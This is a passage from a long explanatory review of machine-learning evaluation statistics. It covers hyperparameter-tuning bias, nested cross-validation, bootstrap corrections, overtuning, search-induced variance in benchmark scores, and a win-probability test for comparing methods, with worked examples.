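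In 35 of the 40 combinations, tuning on the test set inflated scores by less, on average, than the run-to-run standard deviation of clean test scores, which were obtained without such tuning. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, the inflation was 0.08 to 0.18 points and the standard deviation was 0.21 to 0.29. The ratio of inflation to standard deviation was largest for DistilBERT, a small language model, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where the inflation was 2.81 points and the standard deviation was 2.25. The run-to-run variation comes from the data split and the seeds as well as the search, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

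Tuning on the test set also had little effect on rankings when every model in a comparison was tuned that way. When only one model was, 18 of the 40 changed rank. When all of them were, only two changed rank, and both belonged to pairs too close to tell apart anyway. Much of the bias cancels between methods tuned with the same kind of search on the same data. Fregonara and colleagues used only random search with 30 trials and acknowledge that search methods that learn from earlier results could exploit the test set more.

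### Nested cross-validation

Someone with little data may not be able to spare a test set and will want to use cross-validation both to choose the configuration and to estimate its accuracy. Statisticians have long known that these are separate tasks. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* credits Stone, one of the inventors of cross-validation, with first distinguishing "cross-validatory choice" from "cross-validatory assessment". Nested cross-validation does both by running one cross-validation loop inside another.

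With the 10,000 reviews, the researcher could divide the data into ten outer folds of 1,000 and set the first aside. To run the search, the researcher splits the other 9,000 reviews into five inner folds, trains each of the 20 configurations five times on 7,200 reviews, scores it each time on the remaining 1,800, and picks the configuration with the best average. The researcher then trains that configuration on all 9,000 reviews and scores it on the 1,000 set aside. The researcher repeats the whole procedure, including the search, for each of the other nine outer folds. The average of the ten outer scores estimates the accuracy of the pipeline when it has 9,000 reviews to work with.

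The ten searches may choose ten different configurations, but Tsamardinos and colleagues advise against deploying any of the ten models. The researcher instead runs the search once more on all 10,000 reviews and deploys the resulting model.

Nested cross-validation takes roughly outer folds × inner folds × configurations training runs, here 10 × 5 × 20 = 1,000. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the exact count as outer folds × (inner folds × configurations + 1). The extra run in each outer fold retrains the winning configuration, which brings the total to 1,010. The final search, which selects the model to deploy, takes another 101 runs. The original study used a single split and needed 20.

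Every choice the researcher made by looking at scores belongs inside the inner loop. In *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) point out that this includes preprocessing choices, such as how to fill in missing values. Users often try several options by hand without realising that they are tuning, and then neither report it nor allow for it in the evaluation.

On 13 standard datasets, Cawley and Talbot compared ten-fold cross-validation with a new hyperparameter search in every fold against the same procedure with one configuration chosen beforehand on all the data. Choosing the configuration beforehand lowered the estimated error rate on all 13, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points, even though there were only two hyperparameters to tune. The largest bias was on a breast cancer dataset, where the error rates of three competing classifiers were within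 about 0.2 points of each other in a separate, unbiased comparison.

In Varma and Simon's simulations, nested cross-validation gave error estimates that were close to the true error but too high. The average estimate was 54.2% for shrunken centroids on pure noise, where the true error was 50.0%, and 35.3% for support vector machines on data with ten informative features, where the true error was 32.0%. Varma and Simon attribute both gaps to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That cannot explain the first gap, because the true error on pure noise is 50% for any amount of training data. A likelier cause is that they left out one sample at a time from two classes of 20. The left-out sample's class is then always in the minority during training, which biases the classifier towards the other class.

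Repeating the search in every outer fold also changes what the spread between folds measures. When all ten folds use one fixed configuration, their scores differ because of the test items, the seeds and the training data. In nested cross-validation, they also differ because the searches may choose different configurations, so the spread includes some variation from tuning.

The spread of scores across outer folds may capture only part of the variation that the search adds. If the researcher tries the same 20 candidates in every fold, the spread reflects chance variation in the development data but not in which candidates were drawn from the search space. The outer training sets also overlap heavily, so the searches tend to choose more similar configurations than independent searches would. A fold of 1,000 reviews has a standard error of 1.13 points from the test items alone. Adding the invented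 seed variation of 0.5 points gives a standard deviation of 1.24 between folds, and adding the 0.7 for the search raises it only to 1.42. Ten scores are too few to detect that difference. The scores are also not independent, even with nesting, so the usual standard error across folds is still too small.

### Correcting the bias without more training

Tsamardinos and colleagues propose a cheaper way to remove the bias. Ordinary cross-validation already produces a prediction for every example from every configuration, made by a model that had not trained on that example. They arrange these predictions in a table with one row per example and one column per configuration, and apply the bootstrap to the rows:

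1. Draw as many rows as the table has, with replacement. On average this picks about 63% of the examples at least once.
2. Find the configuration with the best score on the drawn rows.
3. Score that configuration on the rows left out of the draw.
4. Repeat several hundred times or more and average the scores from step 3.

Each repetition simulates selecting a configuration and then testing it on data not used in the selection. This takes only arithmetic on stored predictions, so the repetitions add no training runs to the original cross-validation. With ten folds and 20 configurations, the total is 201 training runs, including the one for the final model. Nested cross-validation with ten outer and nine inner folds would take 2,011 by the same paper's count.

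In simulations with 20 to 1,000 examples and 50 to 2,000 configurations, the best configuration's uncorrected score overstated its accuracy by as much as 17 points. Nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. The bootstrap estimate was somewhat pessimistic, underestimating accuracy by 1.3 points more than nested cross-validation on average and by 3.4 points more in the worst case, which had only 20 examples. On nine real datasets, with 610 configurations, both methods had low bias, though the results varied between datasets. The uncorrected score was clearly optimistic for samples of up to 100 examples and much less so at 500.

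An older shortcut by Tibshirani and Tibshirani fares worse. It estimates the bias by comparing, in each fold, the overall winner with that fold's best configuration. If each fold holds a single example, some configuration will nearly always predict it correctly, and the method can then double a 70% error rate to an impossible 140%.

The middle 95% of the bootstrap scores also gives a confidence interval. On the real datasets, these intervals were mostly too wide when samples were small. At 500 examples they missed the true value too often, mainly because the estimate was too pessimistic on two datasets. Each repetition selects the best configuration again, so the interval includes chance variation in the development examples. It leaves out the rest of the tuning variation because the configurations and the trained models behind the table stay the same.

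### When tuning makes the model worse

A noisy search can also discard a better configuration than the one it finally selects. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) calls this overtuning and distinguishes it from meta-overfitting, the bias in the winning score. At each point in a search, the leader is the configuration with the best development score so far. Overtuning is how much worse the final leader's true performance is than the best true performance of any leader during the search.

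Suppose the first configuration in the review study has a true accuracy of 84.0%, a later leader has 85.4%, and the final winner has 85.0%. The overtuning is the 0.4-point drop from the later leader to the final winner. Dividing this by the 1.4 points the search had gained at its best gives a relative overtuning of 0.29. A value above 1 means that the search ended with a configuration worse than the first.

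Schneider and colleagues calculated this for published searches from seven earlier studies. About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning. In about 10%, the relative value was above 1, so the selected configuration generalized worse than the default or the first one tried. That rate ranged from almost zero in one collection to over 15% in two others.

These percentages exclude the 38.5% of searches in which tuning improved the test score by less than 0.001 at best, because the ratio becomes unstable when the gain is close to zero. Some of those searches may also have ended below their starting point, so the rate among all searches could be higher or lower than 10%. The measurement itself has a selection bias because it compares the final leader with the best of several noisy test scores, which will make some harmless choices look like mistakes.

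In an analysis of 14,400 random searches, each with 500 configurations, the odds of overtuning were about half as high on datasets of 5,000 examples as on datasets of 500. Replacing a single development split with five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation cut the odds by about 38%. Longer searches raised the odds, but the effect levelled off.

A search procedure can increase the bias in the winner's score and still select better configurations. Normally all configurations in a search share one development split, but some searches in the same data drew a new split for each configuration. Among searches that used a single split per configuration and scored by AUC (a measure, up to 1, of how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones), drawing new splits raised the winner's bias by 0.055. The correlation formula predicts a rise, because the configurations no longer share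 their errors. Yet the selected configurations were closer by 0.006 to the best one tried. A researcher who judged the two procedures by the gap between development and test scores would therefore have preferred the shared split, even though it selected worse configurations.

Having many hyperparameters makes overtuning worse. Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of a classifier, one with a single scale setting for all input features and one with a separate setting for each. The second version can reproduce the first exactly, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. On a heart disease dataset with 13 features, it scored better on the criterion used for tuning, but its test error was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simpler version. Across the 13 datasets in the comparison, the second version was significantly better on only one and significantly worse on most.

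### When the bias does little harm

In *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, Wainer and Cawley (2018) asked whether a practitioner who only wants a good classifier needs the nested procedure. They compared it with what they call flat cross-validation, which chooses between algorithms using the biased score of each one's best configuration. They tested 12 algorithms on 115 two-class datasets.

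The two procedures chose the same algorithm in 62% of cases, or 71% when the choice was restricted to the three strongest algorithms. When they disagreed, the choice rarely mattered, because the difference in accuracy on fresh data was typically smaller than the error in the nested estimate. This is consistent with a selection bias that is about the same for every candidate, which would not change their ranking. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, which studies models that predict a molecule's properties from its structure, adds that the bias may be negligible if the search compares only a few stable models.

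The finding concerns which classifier to use on the data at hand. It does not mean that the flat score is a fair estimate of accuracy, and Wainer and Cawley rule out using flat scores as scientific evidence that one algorithm is better than another. In their own rankings, for example, which were averaged over the datasets, gradient boosting came first by flat scores but third by nested ones. It had three hyperparameters, while the two algorithms ahead of it in the nested ranking had two each, and Wainer and Cawley suspect that the extra one gave it more flexibility to fit the development data. None of the 12 algorithms had more than three hyperparameters. Wainer and Cawley are less confident that flat selection is safe when the candidates have very different numbers of hyperparameters, as they do when one is a deep network.

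## Repeating the whole search

A researcher with enough computing power can measure how much the search adds to the variance of a test score by repeating the whole search many times and comparing the scores. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, did this on five tasks, which took about eight years of processing time on a graphics card. Their models were ordinary for the time but are small by today's standards. They included VGG11 (an image classifier from 2014), BERT (a language model from 2018) and a network with a single hidden layer. The sizes of the effects they found may not carry over to current models, but their analysis of what a repeated search measures doesn't depend on the model.

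### Random factors in training and in the search

Bouthillier and colleagues treat a benchmark score as one draw from a distribution, and they sort the random factors behind it into two groups. The first group, $\xi_O$, affects a single training run. It includes the split into training and test sets, the initial weights, the order of the data, random data augmentation and dropout. The second group, $\xi_H$, affects the search. It includes the configurations that a random search draws, the exact position of the points in a grid search, and how the search splits its data into training and development sets. A manual search has such factors too, because its result depends on arbitrary choices by the person running it.

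Write $S^{tv}$ for the training and development data together, HOpt for the search and Opt for training. The pipeline first searches and then trains the winner:

$$\hat h=\mathrm{Opt}\big(S^{tv},\,\mathrm{HOpt}(S^{tv})\big).$$

The score is the performance of the model $\hat h$ on the examples left for testing. The target quantity $\mu$ is the average of that score over both groups of random factors, including all the random ways of splitting the dataset. This is pipeline accuracy restricted to splits of the same finite dataset. Because of this restriction, a researcher can estimate $\mu$ as precisely as the computing budget allows. Luo and Barber's result, described earlier, rules out such precision for an average over entirely fresh datasets.

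### Two ways to collect the scores

The *ideal estimator* of $\mu$ repeats everything:

1. Split the dataset at random into a part for training and development and a part for testing.
2. Run a new search of $T$ trials on the first part.
3. Train the winning configuration with a new seed and score it on the test part.
4. Go back to step 1 until there are $k$ scores, and average them.

The *fixed-search estimator* runs one search and keeps the best configuration. It then trains that configuration $k$ times, changing the seed, the split or both, and averages the scores. Most published averages over seeds use this estimator.

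To produce $k$ scores with $T$ trials per search, the ideal estimator needs $k(T+1)$ training runs and the fixed-search estimator needs $T+k$. With 100 scores and 200 trials per search, that is 20,100 runs compared with 300.

Bouthillier and colleagues call the single-search estimator biased, because a configuration that suits one split and one seed may suit others less well. After any one search, the average score converges to the accuracy of the configuration that search found, rather than to $\mu$. Some searches find better configurations than others, so most of this bias should cancel over many repetitions of the whole study. In their simulations, they model the bias as a random shift with a mean of zero.

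The lower-compute estimator has a second flaw. When it redraws the split, examples that helped to choose the configuration can appear in a later test set, which causes the bias that Cawley and Talbot measured. In the 2021 experiments, only the task with the one-hidden-layer network clearly avoids this bias, because its training, development and test examples come from three separate pools.

### Why more seeds stop helping

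Let the score of run $j$ after search $i$ be

$$Y_{ij}=\mu+h_i+r_{ij}.$$

The search effect $h_i$ is how far the configuration found by search $i$ performs above or below the average. The run effect $r_{ij}$ contains everything that changes when the researcher trains and tests again. Suppose the two effects are independent, with mean zero and variances $\sigma_H^2$ and $\sigma_R^2$.

In the ideal estimator, each score has its own search effect and its own run effect, so the variance of the average is $(\sigma_H^2+\sigma_R^2)/k$. In the fixed-search estimator, all $k$ scores have the same search effect. Averaging shrinks the run effects but leaves the search effect as it was:

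$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{cheap average})=\sigma_H^2+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{k}.$$

Bouthillier and colleagues express the same thing through a correlation. Two scores that share a search also share $h_i$, so over repetitions of the whole study their correlation is $\rho=\sigma_H^2/(\sigma_H^2+\sigma_R^2)$. If $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of one score, their formula is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2 .$$

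Replacing $\rho\sigma^2$ with $\sigma_H^2$ and $\sigma^2$ with $\sigma_H^2+\sigma_R^2$ recovers the previous expression. Nadeau and Bengio's variance for overlapping splits has the same form, but the correlation there comes from shared data instead of a shared search.

Dividing $\sigma^2$ by the variance of the average of $k$ low-compute runs gives the equivalent number of ideal runs, $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$. With a correlation of 0.1, 10 low-compute runs are equivalent to 5.3 ideal runs, 100 to 9.2 and 1,000 to 9.9. The equivalent number can't exceed $1/\rho$, which is 10 in this case.

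This can't be detected from the scores themselves, because a search effect moves all of them up or down together and their spread reflects only $\sigma_R^2$. If a researcher divides that spread by $\sqrt{k}$, the resulting standard error falls towards zero as $k$ grows, but the actual error does not.

The review study's invented variances were 0.64 for test items, 0.25 for seeds and 0.49 for the search. With 100 scores and 20 trials per search, they give:

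| Procedure | Training runs | Variance of the average | Worth in ideal runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New search, split and seed each time | 2,100 | 0.014 | 100 |
| One search, new split and seed each time | 120 | 0.50 | 2.8 |
| One search and split, new seed each time | 120 | 1.13 | 1.2 |

In the last row, the 100 scores would have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so the researcher could report an interval of ±0.1 points around their average. But that average would typically differ from the pipeline accuracy by about a point.

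The bottom two rows take the same amount of compute and differ only in whether the split changes. Keeping the split fixed gives all 100 scores the same lucky or unlucky test set, and averaging can't shrink an effect that every score shares. This is why Bouthillier and colleagues conclude that an estimator with more sources of variation comes closer to the truth, a result they call counter-intuitive.

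The table simplifies by treating the test reviews in each new split as independent, when splits of the same 10,000 reviews overlap. If the target is accuracy on the whole population of reviews, some variance remains however many splits the researcher draws. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* includes this remaining variance as a covariance between splits, while the 2021 paper's target $\mu$ excludes it by definition.

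### Five tasks, 200 seeds and 20 searches

Two of the five tasks used images. VGG11 sorted the 60,000 small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and a network built on ResNet18 labelled every pixel in the 2,913 images of PascalVOC. In two language tasks, BERT predicted whether a sentence from a film review was favourable (SST-2, about 68,000 entries) and whether one piece of text followed from another (RTE, about 2,500 entries). In the fifth task, the one-hidden-layer network predicted how strongly a peptide (a short protein fragment) binds to a protein of the immune system.

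To measure the effects of the training factors, Bouthillier and colleagues fixed the hyperparameters at reasonable values and changed one factor at a time, using 200 seeds for each. For the data, they sampled training examples with replacement and tested on examples left out of the sample. They also trained 200 times with every seed fixed to see what variation remained. Results still varied for image segmentation, because they could not make that pipeline perfectly reproducible. In the other tasks, using a different graphics card model or software version was enough to change the results.

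To measure the variation caused by the search, they held the training factors fixed and ran 20 independent searches with each of three methods (random search, Bayesian search and grid search), using up to 200 trials per search. Ordinary grid search would return the same configuration every time, so they moved each end of the grid at random by up to half a step to imitate another researcher choosing a slightly different range.

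Data sampling was the largest source of variance. Weight initialization generally contributed less than half as much, about the same as data order. On average, the three search methods contributed about as much as weight initialization.

Data sampling, the largest source of variation, contributed about as much as the formula behind the review study's "plus or minus 1.6" predicts. Most of its contribution was therefore noise from a limited test set, which the usual interval already covers.

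On these figures, the usual interval is moderately too narrow. If the data variance is 1 and the search variance is 0.5, towards the high end of the reported values, the correct standard error is $\sqrt{1.5}$, or 1.22 times the usual one. A 95% interval that leaves out the search then has a true coverage of about 89%. Adding another 0.5 each for initialization and data order brings the factor to 1.58 and the coverage to about 79%. The omission matters more in a paired comparison of two methods, as in the earlier example.

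Even the factor of 1.58 is only a guide, because Bouthillier and colleagues warn that the contributions are not independent and do not add up to the total variance. Suppose, for example, that a score is half a point above average when the initial weights and the data order suit each other, and half a point below when they do not. Changing the weights alone, the order alone or both together gives a variance of 0.25. Adding the two separate contributions would therefore give 0.5, twice the true total.

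The share that they attribute to the search is also uncertain. With only 20 searches per task, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.76 to 1.46 times the estimate, if the scores are normally distributed. The share may also be too low for a typical new method, because the search spaces had only two to four hyperparameters and Bouthillier and colleagues built them to include values that earlier studies had found to be optimal. All 20 searches on a task also used the same data split, so the figure omits the variation due to which development examples the researcher happens to have, the effect that Cawley and Talbot isolated.

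The comparison with initialization also depends on the model. Every BERT run started from the same pretrained weights, and the seed set only the weights of the final classifier, so another source of variation could match initialization without being large. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* gives more recent support for the rough equality, at least among the best quarter of configurations, where variation between configurations is comparable to variation between seeds.

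Longer searches would probably not have made the results much more consistent. In most cases, the standard deviation between searches levelled off within the first 50 of the 200 trials. Searches on the BERT tasks showed signs of slight overfitting to the development data. Bouthillier and colleagues expect a different pattern in more complex search spaces, such as those that include the network's design.

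### How many ideal runs a cheap run is worth

Bouthillier and colleagues then compared the estimators, using up to 100 scores for each. They repeated the fixed-search estimator 20 times from different starting points to see how much its average varied. They needed only one batch of ideal runs, because its scores are independent.

They tried three versions of the fixed-search estimator. The first changed only the initial weights, which they describe as the predominant approach in the literature. Even on RTE, where this version did best, its 100 scores gave an estimate about as precise as one from two ideal runs. The second changed only the data split and matched between two and ten ideal runs, depending on the task. The third changed everything except the search and did best overall, matching between two and 100. By the formula above, matching two ideal runs implies a correlation of about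 0.5 between scores, and matching ten implies about 0.09.

The figure of 100 comes from the peptide task, the only one in which the low-compute estimator matched the ideal one. Bouthillier and colleagues suspect this was because the search contributed little variance there. They also split each estimator's error into bias and variance. All three low-compute versions had about the same bias, but the variance fell sharply as they randomized more factors and the scores became less correlated.

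A hundred ideal runs took 1,070 hours and a hundred fixed-search runs took 21. The 51-fold reduction in computation given in the paper's abstract compares two estimators that are not equally accurate. Two ideal runs, at 10.7 hours each, also take about 21 hours, so on a task where they are as accurate as 100 fixed-search runs, the researcher could run the whole search twice instead. The fixed-search estimator saves computation on tasks where the search adds little uncertainty, but the researcher can't tell from a single search which tasks those are. Varying only the initial weights was never clearly better than two full searches.

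### How often A beats B

Two methods can have different averages by chance, so Bouthillier and colleagues propose a test that compares whole distributions of scores. They define $P(A>B)$ as the probability that method A scores higher than method B when each runs once. A value of 0.5 means neither has an advantage. To estimate it, a researcher trains both methods on the same $k$ random splits, with the same seeds where that makes sense, and calculates the share of pairs in which A scores higher.

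The researcher then applies the bootstrap to the pairs to get a 95% confidence interval for that share. The rule has two conditions:

- The result is statistically significant if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5.
- It is meaningful if the upper end is above a threshold $\gamma$, for which they recommend 0.75.

A counts as better only if its advantage is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. If A wins 65 of 100 pairs, the confidence interval for its win rate is roughly 0.55 to 0.74, so the advantage is statistically significant but too small to count.

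The second condition is weaker than it sounds because it applies to the upper end of the interval, not to the estimate. With 20 wins in 29 pairs, the estimate is 0.69 and the interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.86, so A passes even though the estimate is below the threshold of 0.75. Since 20 is the smallest number of wins out of 29 that is significant, the threshold never changes the verdict with that many pairs.

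Twenty-nine is the number of runs that Bouthillier and colleagues recommend. It comes from a standard formula for the sample size,

$$N\ge\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta)}{\sqrt6\,(\tfrac12-\gamma)}\right)^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of false positives, $\beta$ is the accepted rate of false negatives and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With both rates at 5% and $\gamma=0.75$, the numerator is 3.29, the denominator is 0.61 in size, and $N$ is 29. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.55 raises it to 722, which few researchers could afford.

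That formula belongs to the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every score of A with every score of B. Counting wins in matched pairs uses less information. If A truly wins 75% of the time and the pairs are independent, the chance of at least 20 wins in 29 is 83%, so the test misses about 17% of such differences rather than 5%.

Bouthillier and colleagues checked the error rates by simulation. They drew scores from normal distributions with the variances they had measured and varied how far apart the two methods were. Each method had 50 runs, except in the comparison of single scores.

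| Rule for deciding that A is better | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| One run each, difference above a fixed threshold | about 10% | about 75% |
| Average of 50 runs, same threshold | under 5% | about 90% |
| Their test on $P(A>B)$ | about 5% | about 30% |

The fixed threshold was 1.9952 standard deviations of a single score (about 2σ), chosen to match the average improvement in published results. The first row is easy to reproduce. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of 1.41σ, so it exceeds 2σ by chance about 8% of the time. If A truly wins 75% of the time, the real difference is 0.95σ, and a single comparison exceeds the threshold only 23% of the time.

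The poor result for averages comes from the same threshold. With 50 runs each, the averages are precise, but the rule still requires a difference of 2σ, at which A wins about 92% of the time. As Bouthillier and colleagues acknowledge, an ordinary t-test would lower the threshold as the runs accumulate. Most of the improvement in the last row is therefore relative to a fixed threshold, and does not show that counting wins is better than a t-test.

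The 30% false-negative rate in the last row is for the estimator that uses one search per method. With a new search for every run, the test performed almost as well as an oracle that used the true variances. The 5% false-positive rate needs more caution, because Bouthillier and colleagues say that they cannot guarantee the nominal rate when each method has only one search. Under the search-effect model with a correlation of 0.1, if two equally good pipelines each have 50 runs from a single search, the false-positive rate is about 16%, compared with about 2% when every run has its own search. The simulated rate of 5% was probably lower than 16% because it also covers cases in which A is worse than B.

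The 0.75 threshold becomes useful when there are many runs. In the same model, with 1,000 runs from a single search per method, A comes out "significantly" better in about 40% of comparisons between equal pipelines, because even a small difference in search luck becomes detectable. Few of those differences are large enough to bring the upper end of the interval above 0.75, so A meets the full rule in only about 4% of comparisons.

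### Objections to the threshold

Bouthillier and colleagues report that 0.75 worked well across their five tasks, but leave the final choice to the standards of each research community. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) recommends 0.70 for its own estimate of the probability that one algorithm beats another. In one set of 120 pairs, that cut-off missed 16 differences found by a standard procedure for comparing classifiers across datasets, and 38 found by pairwise Wilcoxon tests. *Position* (2026), which examines how fragile claims of state-of-the-art performance are, uses a win rate of 0.6 and calls it lenient compared with 0.75. But its win rate is the share of tasks on which a method wins, not the share of repeated runs on one task.

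A more serious objection is that the probability of winning doesn't measure the size of the win. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) makes this criticism even though it adopts the 0.75 criterion, and it also warns that yes-or-no tests can mislead. In the review study, the difference between two single scores had a standard deviation of 1.32 points, so a 75% chance of winning corresponds to a true advantage of 0.9 points. If the noise were a tenth as large, an advantage of 0.09 points would be enough. A reader deciding whether to switch methods would want to know how large the advantage is, so the average difference and its interval should be reported with $P(A>B)$.

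### When scores are not normal

The simulated error rates are based on the assumption that scores follow a normal distribution. Bouthillier and colleagues checked this assumption on their own tasks and found distributions very close to normal on all except SST-2, where the test set was so small that only certain scores were possible. Even there, the distribution was roughly symmetrical.

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) found that scores vary much more in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, than in supervised learning, where it learns from labelled examples. All five of the 2021 tasks were supervised. Tanaka and Mahmood ran two reinforcement learning algorithms 100 times on each of 59 control tasks, always with the same hyperparameters. A normality test at the 5% level found a significant departure in about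 68% of the resulting distributions. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of one algorithm's runs failed, and all the failed runs scored more than one standard deviation from the mean.

Language models trained with different seeds can also split into two groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, reset the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, with 80 different seeds and trained each copy further. A tenth of the training data came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. One group of models scored close to 0% because it had not learned to answer in the required format, and the other reached at least the 25% that guessing would give. The split also appeared in the loss, which has no threshold for a correct answer. It disappeared with more MMLU data, and with a model three times larger trained on the same data. A split therefore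 seems most likely when a model is only just able to learn a task.

These results cast more doubt on the simulated error rates than on the test itself, because counting wins requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. But a count of wins doesn't show how large the losses are. Suppose method A scores 86 in 80% of its runs and 60 in the rest, while method B always scores 85. $P(A>B)$ is 0.8, so with enough runs A passes the test, although its average is only 80.8. Someone who can train several models and keep the best on development data might still prefer A, but someone who can train only one probably would not.

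The test also cannot be used to compare finished models that the researcher did not train, such as those available only through a company's interface. The researcher cannot repeat the search or change the training seed, so the test data is the only remaining source of variation, as Bouthillier and colleagues point out.

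## How far hyperparameter choice moves scores and rankings

In experiments by Bouthillier and colleagues, repeating the hyperparameter search changed scores about as much as changing the initial weights did. Other studies report that hyperparameters matter far more than seeds. Both results can be right, because a researcher can measure variation across every configuration in the search space, among good configurations, or among the winners of repeated searches, and these differ enormously in size. Of the three, only the variation among winners belongs in an interval for a tuned pipeline's score.

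### All configurations, good configurations and winners

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best configuration in the review study's search space has a true accuracy of 86%. The others fall short of it by anything from 0 to 12 points, and every shortfall in that range is equally likely. For the moment, ignore noise, so that each search keeps the best configuration it tried. If the shortfalls are spread evenly from 0 to $w$, the winners of repeated searches with $n$ trials have a standard deviation of

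$$w\sqrt{\frac{n}{(n+1)^2(n+2)}}.$$

| Spread among | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|
| All configurations in the search space | 3.46 |
| The best quarter of configurations | 0.87 |
| Winners of 20-trial searches | 0.54 |
| Winners of 100-trial searches | 0.12 |

Each extra trial reduces the spread among the winners' scores but doesn't change the spread across the search space. With only one trial, the winner is a random draw from that space, so its score has the full standard deviation of 3.46 points.

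Real searches choose hyperparameters by noisy development scores. If each score contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the spread among winners of 20-trial searches rises from 0.54 to about 0.63, close to the 0.7 assumed in the earlier examples. Noise also makes longer searches help less than the table suggests.

Confusing these quantities gives a badly wrong interval. With the earlier variances for test reviews and seeds, a search term of 0.63 gives an interval of ±2.2 points for pipeline accuracy. A researcher who used the spread of the whole search space instead would report ±7.0, which would be correct only if people published the score of a randomly chosen configuration.

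### 162,864 trained policies

The largest recent measurement comes from *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, published in September 2026. It covers offline policy learning, in which an algorithm learns how to act only from recorded behaviour. The researchers trained 162,864 policies (programs that choose actions) with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million hours of graphics-card time. Half the datasets involve continuous control, such as steering a simulated robot hand or walking through a maze, and half come from Atari games. Most algorithms had about 200 trials per dataset.

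For each pair of algorithm and dataset, the researchers compared the spread of scores across configurations with the spread across five seeds of one good configuration (the one at the 95th percentile). Both spreads were measured relative to the mean score. Scores varied more across configurations than across seeds in 92% of the 731 pairs, or in 83% once the researchers removed outlying configurations. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two spreads were comparable.

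The 92% figure depends on how wide the search ranges are. Most of the learning rates ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01, a factor of a thousand, and a range that wide can include settings at which training fails. The researchers checked whether the best tenth of trials lay near the edges of the ranges more often than trials in general. The median difference was only 0.1 percentage points, so the ranges were probably not too narrow. But ranges that are far too wide would also pass this check, and they would inflate the spread across configurations.

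In the comparison within the best quarter, each configuration has only one score, which includes the luck of its training run. If the scores of good configurations differ by no more than the scores of repeated seeds, the configurations may perform almost equally well. However, keeping only the highest scores artificially narrows their spread.

Variation comparable to that from seeds can still matter. At one of the variance spikes in *A Tale of Two Variances*, where both training samples and seeds varied, a single run came within 10% of the average only 5.9% of the time.

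The JumpStart researchers used the similarity among good configurations to avoid training more seeds. For each algorithm and dataset, they averaged the scores of the best quarter of configurations and built a leaderboard from the averages. They then compared it with a leaderboard from the seeded runs, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair the same way and −1 when they reverse every pair. In continuous control, τ was 0.94 on one summary score and 0.83 on another. With about ten algorithms, this means roughly one pair switched order on the first score and three or four on the second.

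The close agreement may be partly luck. The average of the best quarter lies near the 87th percentile of configurations, while the seeded runs used the configuration at the 95th. Some of that configuration's high rank was probably selection bias, which retraining removed. The method looks reasonable for ranking algorithms by how well a good configuration performs, but it does not estimate how much the winners of repeated searches would vary.

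### Scores settle before rankings

In continuous control, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials. The ranking of the algorithms took longer to approach the ranking from the full search, probably because the strongest algorithms had similar overall scores, so a late gain too small to notice on a graph could still swap two of them. Someone who stops searching when the score levels off may therefore have a good policy but an unreliable ranking.

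The reverse happened on Atari, where the ranking came close to its final order within 10 to 25 trials while the best scores kept rising. No single number of trials is enough to settle both the ranking and the best scores on every kind of task.

Tuning also changed the ranking of published methods. The researchers compared the tuned versions with the original programs on 49 datasets, running the originals with their authors' recommended hyperparameters or the closest available ones. Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) ranked above Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) before tuning but below it afterward, both on the average of the middle half of scores and on the average shortfall from expert performance. Tuning may not account for the whole change, because the two sets of runs also used different implementations.

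Tuning also helped behaviour cloning, which simply imitates the recorded actions. It often appears near the bottom of earlier leaderboards, but here it ranked near the middle in continuous control. On Atari, a version that trains only on the better recordings came first.

The effect on absolute scores was large. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the policy that generated the data gets 1. Averaged over six algorithms and 25 held-out environments, a software library's default hyperparameters scored 0.47, defaults derived from good configurations on other environments scored 0.70, and full tuning scored 0.93. The tuned figure is the average of the best quarter, so it includes some selection bias.

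One to three hyperparameters usually accounted for most of an algorithm's sensitivity, but not always the same ones. On Atari, the learning rate had the most influence for every algorithm. In continuous control, the discount factor (the weight on future rewards) had the most influence for BCQ, and the number of hidden units did for Decision Transformer, which treats control as sequence prediction. A researcher who tunes only the learning rate may therefore miss the most influential setting and underestimate one method more than another.

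These rankings depend on the choice of datasets as well as hyperparameters. When the researchers drew random subsets of 10 from the 57 continuous-control datasets, 24.7% of the subsets had a different winner from the full collection. With subsets of 20, 15.5% did. Even with perfect tuning, researchers can therefore pick the wrong algorithm if they test on too few tasks.

### Two search spaces, opposite conclusions

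Repeating a search measures how much results vary by chance within one search space, but not how they would differ in another space. Cooper, Lu and colleagues demonstrated this problem in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (2021) by training the image classifier VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with three optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to a model's weights. The optimizers were stochastic gradient descent (SGD), SGD with momentum, and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

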